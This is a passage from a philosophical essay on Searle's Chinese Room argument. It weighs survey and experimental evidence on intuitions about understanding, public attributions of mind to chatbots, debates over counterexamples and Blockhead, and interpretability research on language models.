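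A defender of strong AI might therefore prefer to give up determinate content altogether, but that has a drawback too. He could still claim that a computer running the right program understands Chinese as well as a native speaker does, but he would have to accept that neither the computer nor the speaker is ever thinking about hamburgers rather than undetached parts of hamburgers.

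## Who shares Searle's verdict, and what that shows

Searle and Wakefield each rely on a judgement they expect readers to share. Searle's is that the operator understands no Chinese, and Wakefield's is that our thoughts are about one thing and not another. We have some evidence of how many people agree with Searle, but most of it comes from questions slightly different from his.

### What philosophers say

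In autumn 2020, the organisers of the PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, to give their views on up to 100 questions, and 1,785 finished. One question read "Chinese room: understands or doesn't understand?" According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 67% of the 1,031 who answered accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 18% chose "understands", and about 15% gave some other answer. Another 122 skipped the question or said they didn't know enough to answer. Only about 300 people had the question in their compulsory set, so most of the others had volunteered to answer extra questions. The question was new in 2020, so there is no earlier figure to compare, and the survey closed two years before ChatGPT came out.

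This is a clear majority for Searle's verdict, but not necessarily for his argument. The Churchlands agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese but think he argues for it badly. The survey question also doesn't mention the man in the room. Someone who accepts the virtual mind reply could answer "doesn't understand", because on that view neither the man nor the room understands Chinese. Searle's "plain fact" was about the man, and the share of philosophers who agree with him about that may be much higher than 67%. One respondent rejected the set-up, writing in PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses* that the room was "Not possible (combinatorial explosion)". The respondent presumably meant that there are too many possible conversations for any rule book to cover.

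The survey also gives a little evidence that some people with theories broadly sympathetic to computationalism hesitate to say that the room understands Chinese. Only 18% of respondents said that it does, while 33% of respondents to a separate question accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness. The two questions went to overlapping but not identical groups. If the groups had similar views, at least 46% of the functionalists didn't say that the room understands. However, functionalism about consciousness isn't the same as strong AI, and some functionalists may think that a man with a rule book has the wrong inner organisation.

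Many philosophers who side with Searle about the room also seem to leave open whether a machine could have a mind. Only 27% of respondents rejected or leaned against the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 39% accepted or leaned towards it. Searle could accept that view too, since he never denied that a machine with the right causal powers might think.

AI researchers have been more evenly split. *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) cites a survey of the field in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The paper takes the 51% to be crediting language models with understanding, but the question was about what some model *could* do. The survey is now dated, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field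 as still "deeply divided".

### Companies, robots and people who don't know Chinese

Philosophers have usually read the replies to Searle before anyone surveys them, so their answers may reflect theories as well as intuitions. According to Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen's *Experimental Philosophy*, experimental philosophers often study intuitions by asking people without philosophical training. Researchers have tested many famous thought experiments this way, but no published experiment seems to have asked ordinary people about the Chinese Room itself.

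The closest studies are about groups and robots. In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people were comfortable saying that a company intends to do something, but thought it odd to say that a company feels upset. Two years later, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery described a simple robot to people, who tended to say that it saw red but not that it felt pain. Philosophers tended to deny both. Ordinary people therefore seem to draw a line roughly where Block did. He trusted his own intuition that the nation of China wouldn't be in pain, but not Searle's intuition about thought. These studies don't show what people would say about the operator, since a company that intends to open a branch has employees who understand what a branch is.

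Anyone who ran the missing experiment would have to choose the language carefully. A footnote in *Agentic Large Language Models* calls Searle's framing "tendentious" because it treats a language with 1.3 billion native speakers as unintelligible. Searle only needs a language that the reader doesn't know, so a version for Chinese speakers could use Hungarian. But readers who already find Chinese characters mysterious may be readier to agree that they are just squiggles, so it would be worth checking whether the verdict is as common with a familiar alphabet.

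### Learning the rules without the meaning

In most of these studies, people judge a machine or an imaginary case. In an experiment published in 2005, the psychologist Christian Kaernbach instead put people in something like the operator's position. He taught them the rules of a finite field, a system of arithmetic with a limited number of elements. In a field with five elements, for example, the numbers run from 0 to 4 and then start again, so 3 plus 4 is 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters and didn't tell the participants that they were doing arithmetic. They began with a table of rules and ended up working from memory, as Searle imagines doing in his answer to the systems reply.

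The participants mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of what the letters meant. To test for unconscious knowledge, Kaernbach compared their reaction times with those of a control group who had been told what the letters meant. The two groups were fast and slow on much the same problems. He traced this similarity, which could have indicated hidden understanding, to memory load and to the way one response prepares people for the next. These effects depend only on the symbols and the rules, so he found no evidence of unconscious knowledge of the meaning.

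The experiment gives Searle better evidence than the choir singing in Latin, because the participants produced correct answers as well as sounds. It also counts a little against Hauser's suggestion that the operator might understand without knowing it. The experiment is much weaker as a test of the virtual mind reply, which is how Kaernbach presented it. Defenders of that reply think running a program that can talk about anything might produce a new mind, but none of them claims this of a table of sums. It is also unclear why a separate mind, if there were one, would be detectable in the reaction times of the person running the program.

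Arithmetic is also an awkward choice because mathematicians regard two finite fields as the same if their elements are related in the same way, even if one uses letters and the other numerals. A participant who had mastered the table for a field with seven elements would arguably know everything about that field, though not that he could use it to work out the day of the week four days from now. "Hamburger" is different, because there is more to a hamburger than the relations between words.

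### What people say about chatbots

Surveys about language models involve far more people than any experiment on the Chinese Room. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) cites surveys from 2024 and 2025 in which most participants said that ChatGPT was conscious, although most experts see little or no evidence for this. The 2024 result concerned people in the United States and is already dated. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports that even before language models became popular, people who watched short videos of GPT-3, Alexa and a robot vacuum cleaner attributed some consciousness to all three.

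These findings don't contradict Searle's verdict. Someone chatting with a language model is in the position of the people outside the room, and Searle would expect many such people to be fooled. His thought experiment instead asks readers to go inside and look at how the machine produces its answers. It would be easy to describe the same room to one group from outside and to another from inside and compare their verdicts, but nobody seems to have done this either.

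Whether a machine is conscious is also a separate question from whether it understands. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed picture in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. In November 2024 they recruited 489 American adults with no special knowledge of AI, and kept 470 after excluding those who rushed or failed an attention check. Some watched a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and the rest watched no video. Everyone then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7.

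People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned. The machine and tool videos made no detectable difference to these ratings. The companion video's effect appeared again in August 2025, with 604 new participants. So a few minutes of friendly presentation can raise people's ratings of a machine's mental capacities, at least slightly, but explaining the machinery doesn't seem to lower them. Searle's story also explains the machinery but, unlike the machine video, it asks readers to imagine *being* the machinery.

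Ratings varied widely between capacities. Chen and colleagues grouped the capacities that tended to get similar ratings. "Knowing things", "remembering things" and "reasoning about things" were in a group that averaged 4.60, while "having thoughts" and "holding beliefs" were with emotions in a group that averaged only 1.75. If the individual ratings were close to these averages, people think that a language model knows a good deal but believes hardly anything. Most philosophers would find that puzzling, because they think that knowing something requires believing it. Wilensky, however, had felt the same difference in 1980. Perhaps the participants meant "know" only in the sense in which an adding machine knows how to add.

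Survey answers can be hard to interpret. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that might lie behind someone's statement that a chatbot is conscious. Respondents might be giving the answer they think the researchers expect, showing support for a community of enthusiasts, or playing along as people do with cartoon characters. Some really believe the chatbot is conscious, and a few may be deluded. *The Embodied Hijack* describes a review of earlier research which found that users regularly ascribe beliefs and goals to systems that the users themselves say have none.

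People's reasons for seeing a mind may also have little to do with whether there is one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that people attribute minds partly because they want to connect with somebody, and a lonely person can want this just as much when nobody is there. *AI models as consciousness attributors* cites an earlier survey which found that reflecting on its own thinking and expressing emotion did more to make a language model seem conscious than appearing knowledgeable did. The same cue made some people more inclined to call it conscious and others less. As far as we know, Searle's operator only answered questions about hamburgers, so his answers probably showed neither self-reflection nor emotion.

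It is still unclear whether using these systems changes people's minds about them. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that in the 2024 survey, people more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to it. That could mean that familiarity makes chatbots seem conscious, or that people who already find them lifelike use them more. In the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers announced a study that would follow people through repeated encounters with AI. They described it as "the first empirical test" of how such encounters affect the minds people attribute to AI over time. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, studied conversations between AI assistants and *simulated* users. Nine of the thirteen user characteristics they tried made the simulated users more inclined to treat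 the assistant as having a mind. But the results also depended on which language model simulated the user, so they are better evidence about language models than about people.

### Water in one sense

Wakefield's reply to Searle compares content to water, because what counts as water depends on its hidden nature, however it looks. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested whether people use the word that way. They told participants about Twin Earth, Putnam's imaginary planet with a liquid that looks like water but isn't H2O, and used similar stories about gold and tigers. Participants could answer that the thing is a member of the kind, that it isn't, or that it is in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, isn't truly one.

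They recruited 600 people online, of whom 391 passed two comprehension checks. When the thing on Twin Earth looked just like the real one, their answers were:

| | In one sense yes, in another no | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |

Only a quarter agreed with Putnam that the lookalike isn't water. When the liquid neither looked like water nor was H2O, 81% said it wasn't water. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately, from 1 to 7. For things that looked right, they agreed mildly with both, averaging 4.73 for "there's a sense in which it is" and 4.39 for "there's a sense in which it isn't". Tobia and colleagues conclude that people have two criteria for such kinds: how a thing looks and behaves, and its underlying nature.

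If "understanding" also has two criteria, the operator might meet one and fail the other. If computationalism is true, running the program gives him the underlying nature of someone who understands Chinese, but he doesn't respond as such a person would to a note saying that his lunch is getting cold. Searle would then be right that the operator doesn't understand the note in the everyday sense, but that wouldn't refute a theory about the underlying nature of content.

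That helps Wakefield, but it also weakens his advantage over Block, which was that his reply didn't require anyone to change the concept of understanding. If people have used both criteria all along, Searle can say that he was using the everyday one, and that in this sense strong AI is wrong about the operator. Wakefield can answer that computationalism belongs to science, and Tobia and colleagues found that people rely more on a thing's deeper nature when they think of themselves as being in a scientific setting. Searle and Wakefield would then be right in different senses, and strong AI's claim that a computer "literally" understands would no longer have a clear meaning.

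The experiments don't quite match Wakefield's comparison, though, because they are about things with the right appearance and the wrong nature, whereas the hot ice in the pressure chamber has the right nature and the wrong appearance. Tobia and colleagues mention one finding closer to his case. In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt found that people judged tea to be 91% H2O and salt water only 83%, but presumably they would call the salt water "water" and not the tea. So being mostly H2O isn't enough to make something "water", at least in everyday use. There seems to be no experiment that offers people the three answers about "understanding", although the researchers' wording would need only small changes.

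### What a majority can settle

Philosophers disagree about how much weight intuitions deserve. In the PhilPapers Survey, 49% of respondents accepted or leaned towards "intuition-based philosophy" as one of the most useful methods, and 29% rejected or leaned against it.

Experiments can give us reason to distrust an intuition by showing that it changes when only the wording does. *Zombie Intuitions* examines the judgement that there could be "zombies", beings physically just like people but without consciousness. Using studies of how people use words, surveys and an experiment, it argues that the ordinary associations of the word "zombie" influence this judgement even when the context rules them out. It also warns that such an effect shows only that the judgement is unreliable. To decide between two conflicting judgements, we need to know what causes the effect and which of them it distorts.

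Nobody seems to have found an effect like this for the Chinese Room, and we shouldn't assume there is one. Early experiments suggested that philosophical intuitions varied a lot across groups and situations, but after some twenty years of research they look surprisingly stable. Dennett's suspicion that different details would produce a different verdict about the room is therefore a testable prediction.

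Even a stable verdict that everybody shares can be false. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant discussed a game show in which a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Vos Savant correctly said that switching doubles the contestant's chances of winning the car, but thousands of readers, including some mathematicians, wrote in to say she was wrong. People could settle that dispute by playing the game a few hundred times and recording how often switching wins, but we have no similar way to check whether the Chinese Room has thoughts.

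How much a survey matters therefore depends on what computationalists are claiming. If Wakefield is right that they have a scientific theory of what content is, the 67% of philosophers who share Searle's verdict can't refute it, and even unanimous agreement couldn't. But a computationalist like David Lewis, who thinks common opinion helps determine what the theory is about, would have to count a nearly unanimous verdict on the man in the room against it. Lewis would need to know what ordinary people think about the man, and nobody seems to have run that experiment.

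## How much a thought experiment can prove about machine minds

Even if everyone agreed that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, philosophers would still disagree about what that proved. Some think one clear case can refute a theory, while others think a good enough theory can justify rejecting our judgment about the case. Others have suggested that imagined cases cancel each other out, or that they only show who needs to give an explanation.

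### The same argument about knowledge

A woman reads the time from a stopped station clock that happens to be right. Her belief is true, and she has a good reason for it because station clocks are usually right, but she doesn't know the time. Her case is a counterexample to the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Edmund Gettier published two cases of this kind in 1963, and most philosophers gave up the theory. Weinberg, in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*, recalls that David Lewis named only Gettier and the logician Kurt Gödel as people who may have conclusively refuted a philosophical theory.

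Adapted to the clock, the argument in *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* runs:

1. If knowledge is justified true belief, then the woman knows the time.
2. She doesn't know the time.
3. So knowledge is not justified true belief.

Searle's narrow argument has the same form, so anyone who accepts Gettier's argument can't object to Searle's just because he made up the case. But an argument of this form succeeds only if the verdict in its second line is secure, and even verdicts about knowledge are sometimes disputed. In another well-known example, Henry drives through a district full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one. He believes, correctly and for a good reason, that it is a barn, but people disagree about whether he knows it.

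Williamson (2005), in *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking*, argues that people judge such cases with the same ability they often use to work out what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether a cup would have broken if it had landed on the carpet. They use this ability to judge that a woman in this situation wouldn't know the time. If he is right, Searle doesn't need a special faculty of intuition. But people judge falling cups well because they have seen a lot of things fall, whereas nobody has seen a person run a program that can hold a conversation.

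Imagined cases leave out details that can matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Intuition* explains Williamson's point that someone could fit Gettier's description and still not be a counterexample, because the description doesn't rule out further evidence that would undermine the justification. For example, a woman who reads the correct time from a broken clock might have heard that morning that it was broken. Searle's story leaves out much more, including nearly all of the program, so we can't tell from it whether anyone could fill in the details and still have an operator who understands nothing.

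### When a theory can overrule a case

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, doubts that even Gettier's cases refute the view that knowledge is justified true belief. He points out that intuitions are unreliable in a wide range of cases, and argues that respecting each of the faulty ones would mean replacing a simple, systematic and largely successful theory with a complicated and idiosyncratic one. For example, a zoologist who insisted on respecting the old judgement that whales are fish would need a category of animals that either breathe through gills or are whales.

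The theory that knowledge is justified true belief is simple and gets most cases right, yet philosophers have spent decades on complicated replacements for it. Weatherson suggests that perhaps they should have explained away the intuition that counts against it instead. The "curve-fitting" in Weinberg's title suggests a comparison with a scientist who draws a smooth curve near her data points rather than through every one, because she expects some of her measurements to be wrong.

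Computationalism is simple, and it would cover people, animals and machines. But it is harder to call it largely successful as a theory of content, since the evidence for it is mostly about how mental processes work. Computationalists could also respect Searle's verdict by adding that symbols need the right causal links with the world, which would make their theory only a little more complicated. So they can say that a good enough theory would entitle them to overrule the verdict on the operator, but they don't have one yet.

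### Reasons in place of intuitions

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch deny that philosophers rely on intuitions about cases. In their view, a good thought experiment comes with an argument. Gettier, for example, supported his claim that his characters lacked knowledge by pointing out that what made their beliefs true had nothing to do with their reasons for holding them. Readers can assess that argument whatever their first reaction to the case was, so surveys of those reactions wouldn't matter much.

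This suits Searle, who denied relying on an intuition, but it means we have to examine his reasons. A defender of the old theory of knowledge can see that the woman at the station was merely lucky, and that this matters, before deciding what knowledge is. Searle's reason is that the operator has only rules about the shapes of symbols. A computationalist agrees, but says that following those rules is what gives him Chinese thoughts. Wakefield's charge of begging the question then applies to Searle's reason instead of the intuition. Searle does better to point out that the operator can't say what any Chinese word means, but that is only weak evidence.

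### Equal and opposite stories

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Thagard proposed in 2013 that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one. He considered intuitions unreliable and gave the Chinese Room as an example.

Stories like Searle's can easily be rewritten to support the opposite conclusion. In 1961 the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich, under the name A. Dneprov, published "The Game", in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. They learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. In a different version, another student could have answered that no single cell in a translator's brain knows Portuguese either.

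*Four Challenges to Functionalism* adds details to Searle's story that reverse its effect. Tex, who knows no Chinese, follows a book of rules in a laboratory in Dallas. At first the system always gives the same answer to the same question, and it seems to understand nothing. The rules are then changed to take account of earlier questions, so the conversation sounds natural, and many readers become less sure that the system understands nothing. Next, a radio link connects the room to a robot that moves and talks just as a Cantonese-speaking woman would. The chapter calls her Lin. Lin may believe that she is entering Kowloon, while Tex may not know that Kowloon exists. According to the chapter, the intuition that nothing there understands Chinese has completely faded by this stage.

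Searle would disagree, since he held that adding a robot makes no difference. But even a reader who is convinced by Lin can still believe that Tex understands no Chinese. The two stories conflict only if Searle's is supposed to show that nothing in the room understands. Thagard's rule also seems to have exceptions, since it is hard to think of a story in which someone comes to know the time from a stopped clock. The rule works better as a test, in which a verdict is more trustworthy if nobody can find a convincing story on the other side. Searle's verdict on the man does much better on this test than his verdict on the whole system.

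Thagard also thinks that self-driving cars have refuted the Chinese Room argument. Searle said in 1980 that his car understood nothing, and a car that brakes for cyclists is a better candidate for understanding. But Searle never denied that a program could control a machine well, so self-driving cars refute his argument only if driving well is enough for understanding.

### Who owes an explanation

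Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, agrees with Searle's critics that the system might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, but he doesn't conclude that the argument fails. On his reading, Searle has set the task of explaining *how* a system can understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols doesn't. Until someone does, he thinks, the belief that such a system understands is in doubt.

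Müller thinks that Searle credits the machine with too much. The operator understands his English instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and that some of its symbols refer to things, and may want to learn it. A machine that only handles meaningless symbols starts with no knowledge or desires, and Müller argues that the symbols could never acquire meaning for it. The word "gold", for example, has causal links with jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as with gold. It refers to the metal partly because speakers intend it to, and a system without intentions has no way to choose among the links. Müller suggests that people have something that isn't computational, and that desire is a good candidate.

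A computationalist will answer that desires are computational states too. Müller can't assume that they aren't, because that is part of the dispute. Evolution also makes his view harder to defend, because our distant ancestors had no desires or intentions, and their descendants acquired them without anyone having to intend it. He could reply that this change involved more than computation, but he would need a reason to think so.

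His reading of the Chinese Room doesn't depend on this further argument. On that reading, anyone who claims that a system understands must give a reason. This demand is modest and reasonable but not new, because people who said that Schank's computer understood stories already needed a reason. Searle's story undermines one tempting reason, that if a machine answers questions correctly by following rules, whatever follows the rules must understand the questions. People who merely doubt that Searle has ruled out understanding don't have to meet the demand.

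### Block's nation and Block's machine

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine, which philosophers call Blockhead, that converses by looking up its replies. Its programmers have somehow listed every sensible conversation of a certain length, and the machine finds the conversation so far in the list and prints the next line. It would pass the Turing test, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

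Blockhead, an imagined machine whose replies were all written in advance, counts against the theory that behaving intelligently is all there is to intelligence. Computationalists can agree that it doesn't think, because they care about how a machine produces its answers. *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, which defends a form of functionalism, says Blockhead lacks the rich and complex ways in which a thinker's later thoughts depend on her earlier ones. The conversation determines only which of Blockhead's replies comes up next.

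The population of China thought experiment is a much bigger threat to functionalism, because the population is organised in the same way as a brain. If it has no mind, nearly every kind of functionalism is false. The chapter therefore rejects the intuition that it has no mind, and attributes that intuition to the system's size. A microbe-sized philosopher travelling through a human brain would see simple signals passing between distant objects, and might insist that nothing there could be intelligent.

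The chapter trusts the intuition about the machine, Blockhead, but not the one about a nation that works like a brain. It defends what may look like a convenient choice by arguing that Blockhead resembles cases we know well. A man who can play chess only by asking an expert about every move doesn't understand chess, and a woman who can find square roots only in a printed table doesn't fully understand what they are. We have no similar familiar cases for the nation.

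The Chinese Room falls in between. The operator resembles people we know who copy or recite words they don't understand, but the system as a whole is unlike anything familiar. The room is also easy to confuse with Blockhead. A reader who pictures the operator looking up each question in a long list of questions and answers will be confident that nothing in the room understands Chinese. But that reader is judging Blockhead, which computationalists also think is mindless.

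### Starting from a definition

The AI researchers Herbert Simon and S. A. Eisenstadt argued in 2002 that nobody can settle whether a computer understands without a definition of "understand" that provides a test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two claims they distinguished:

- **Logical strong AI:** a program that passes the Turing test will necessarily understand.
- **Empirical strong AI:** it is possible to program a computer that convincingly satisfies the ordinary criteria of understanding.

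They accepted that Searle had refuted the logical claim, but not the empirical one. They compared the room to Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic until people discovered that he was picking up unconscious cues from his trainer. Close observation would likewise expose the man in the room, they thought, though they didn't explain how. (Telling him in Chinese that his lunch is getting cold would be a start.)

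Simon and Eisenstadt based their own definition of understanding on an idea from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. By their definition, someone understands a word if they have an "intension" for it, which determines what the word applies to. Someone with the right intension for "hamburger" can tell hamburgers from other things. Simon and Eisenstadt discussed three existing programs and argued that computers learn intensions by associating words with what their sensors detect. They concluded that it is easier to establish that a machine understands than that a person does, because we can see exactly how the machine works.

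Computationalists can concede the logical claim without giving up much, since Blockhead would also pass the Turing test and they don't think it understands. But the empirical claim isn't quite the one Searle attacked, because it relies on links with the world as well as on the program. Searle would reply that a program can sort pictures of hamburgers without knowing what they are pictures of. Simon and Eisenstadt also still depend on judgements about particular cases, since the "ordinary criteria of understanding" are the ones people use to make those judgements.

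In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) examines the rule book instead of the man. People outside the room can ask about sums in Chinese, and there are infinitely many sums. A finite book can't list all the answers, so it must contain a method for working them out. Choi thinks the same is true of every open-ended topic. He calculates that even a Blockhead limited to 100-word conversations, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need a table of about 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

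Choi then defines a system's "intelligence density" as log *N* / *C*, where *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and *C* is the length of its full description in bits. Outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict another. The ordinary method for long multiplication takes about 800 bits to write down. There are about 10²ⁿ pairs of *n*-digit numbers, and the base-2 logarithm of this is roughly 6.6*n*, so the density is 6.6*n*/800. The density is about 0.8 for 100-digit numbers and 8 for 1,000-digit numbers, and it keeps rising as *n* grows. A table of answers gets longer with every new multiplication problem, so its density falls towards zero. He says that a system *knows* a subject if its density grows without limit as the subject gets larger.

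Searle could accept most of this. His rule book always contained rules, and he let his opponents choose the program. It also wouldn't matter to him that Blockhead can't fit in the universe, since strong AI is a claim about every possible system. They disagree when Choi claims to refute the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, at least wherever we can specify which outputs are correct. Choi treats meaning as the right selection and ordering of steps to produce correct outputs. Searle agreed from the start that the outputs were correct, but he didn't think meaning consisted of the steps that produce them. Choi acknowledges that he is offering "a competing frame" and not a refutation on Searle's own terms, and he leaves understanding, as opposed to knowing, for later work.

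### What researchers find inside language models

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from a definition that many philosophers would recognise, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected. They then look for signs of this in studies of the inner workings of language models, and distinguish three levels:

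- **Concepts:** the model connects different descriptions of the same thing.
- **Facts:** it connects concepts with one another, such as Michael Jordan with being a basketball player.
- **Principles:** it finds a general rule that replaces a lot of separately memorised facts.

Their main example of a concept comes from a 2024 study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity, or "feature", that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Its strongest responses were all to text or pictures about that bridge. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature helps to produce talk about the bridge rather than just accompanying it.

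Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how a later Claude model, asked for the capital of the state that Dallas is in, first got from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Something closer to a principle appears in "grokking", which Blockhead could never do. A network spends a long time apparently just memorising its training examples, then abruptly starts to get new examples right, usually while becoming simpler inside.

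These findings provide part of the explanation Müller asks for, because they show how a system could connect words with one another and with pictures even if no single part of it understands them. They don't contradict the claim of Searle's operator that he doesn't understand Chinese. If he carried out the same program by hand, his calculations would presumably contain the same features, but each would be spread over a huge number of steps, so it would be hard for him to notice them.

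Whether the feature is *about* the bridge is a further question. Beckmann and Queloz accept that correlating with the bridge isn't enough. They discuss theories on which the feature must also affect what the model does and be capable of error, as when the model took itself for a bridge. But Wakefield's indeterminacy argument applies here too. Whatever makes the feature respond to the bridge also makes it respond to undetached parts of the bridge, and its effects on the model's words can be interpreted either way.

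### Does a definition bring the intuition back?

Keller and Eisenmann point out that there is no agreed definition of understanding. They cite a 2026 framework by the psychologist Huili Chen and colleagues, in which whether a machine understands can depend on the account used. An account based on abilities requires only that the machine behave in the right ways, while an account based on models requires a satisfactory internal picture of the world. Blockhead would meet the first standard but not the second.

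People usually choose between such accounts by checking them against cases. Choi says that his measure matches what people think about everything from rocks to brains, and he suggests comparing it with human judgements of intelligence. Some of its results are surprising. By his measure, a short program that adds numbers of up to 64 binary digits *knows* addition, but a circuit that gives exactly the same answers doesn't, because longer numbers would need a bigger circuit. If enough results like this seemed wrong to us, we would suspect that he had defined something other than intelligence.

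Someone could ignore such judgements and define "understand" however they liked, as Schank did in 1978 to fit his own program. But by 2015 Schank was saying that no computer can "understand when you tell it something". He must have meant the word in its ordinary sense, which was the sense Searle had been talking about.

So choosing a definition still requires intuitions, but they needn't be about strange machines. We can reject a definition of understanding because it fails to distinguish a student who follows a proof from one who has memorized it, and Wakefield doesn't object to using ordinary cases like that. But ordinary cases may not decide between definitions that disagree about the room, just as they couldn't decide between computationalism and the theory that content needs a living brain. Someone who then picks one definition and concludes that the room understands Chinese has either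 relied on an intuition about the room or decided how to use the word "understand".

A definition is still useful, because it separates what we can find out from what we have to decide. Two researchers can agree that a model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and agree about everything it does, but disagree about whether to call this understanding. A definition can also make the question less crude. Keller and Eisenmann object to treating thought as something a machine either has at the human level or lacks completely. Searle accepted that people's understanding comes in degrees but put the computer's at zero. If understanding has several parts, he would have to show that the computer has none of them.

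### What fluent programs change

In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room as science fiction because a program that could pass the Turing test in Chinese was so far out of reach. "What could we possibly learn from such a fanciful conception?" he asked (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Since late 2022 anyone has been able to talk to a fluent program, so this complaint no longer applies. It was never strong, since philosophers still use Putnam's Twin Earth, which is at least as fanciful. But Damper also complained that we have only common sense to go on when we judge the room, and that quantum mechanics has shown how fallible common sense is. Better programs don't resolve that objection, and they don't refute Searle either, because he assumed from the start that the program was perfectly fluent.

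We now know at least one way to write the rule book. The operator would multiply and add numbers, instead of using scripts about restaurants, as Schank's program did, or rules for matching one squiggle with another. Choi puts the size of a language model at about a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the operator used each of them once per word, at one a second, he would need more than 30,000 years to produce one word. It seems even clearer than before that he wouldn't learn any Chinese this way, but it also seems clearer that someone seeing only one multiplication at a time would learn very little about what the whole calculation was doing.

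Some people who agreed with Searle about older programs may also disagree with him about language models. The philosopher Andy Clark agreed with him in 1991 that a computer running Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants, but thought he was wrong to extend this to networks modelled loosely on the brain. Language models are networks of that general kind. But Searle's argument doesn't distinguish between Schank's program and these networks, because ordinary computers run both, and the operator in the room can do whatever an ordinary computer does.

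The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more practical worry. If programs come to use language as well as people do in every context, and we still insist that they don't "really" understand, then nobody will be able to test for real understanding, and it will make no difference to anything we use language for. Searle could reply that it makes a difference to whoever has it, and that each of us can tell in our own case. Even if that's true, it doesn't help anyone find out whether a chatbot understands.

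Asking a chatbot whether it understands doesn't help either. In 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words, but when asked about Searle, it answered that his argument applied to systems like itself. Its training text included people saying that they understand English and philosophers arguing that computers don't, so it could have produced either answer whether or not it understood anything. The operator's report that he knows no Chinese is better evidence, because he gives it in English, which he learned before he started following the program.
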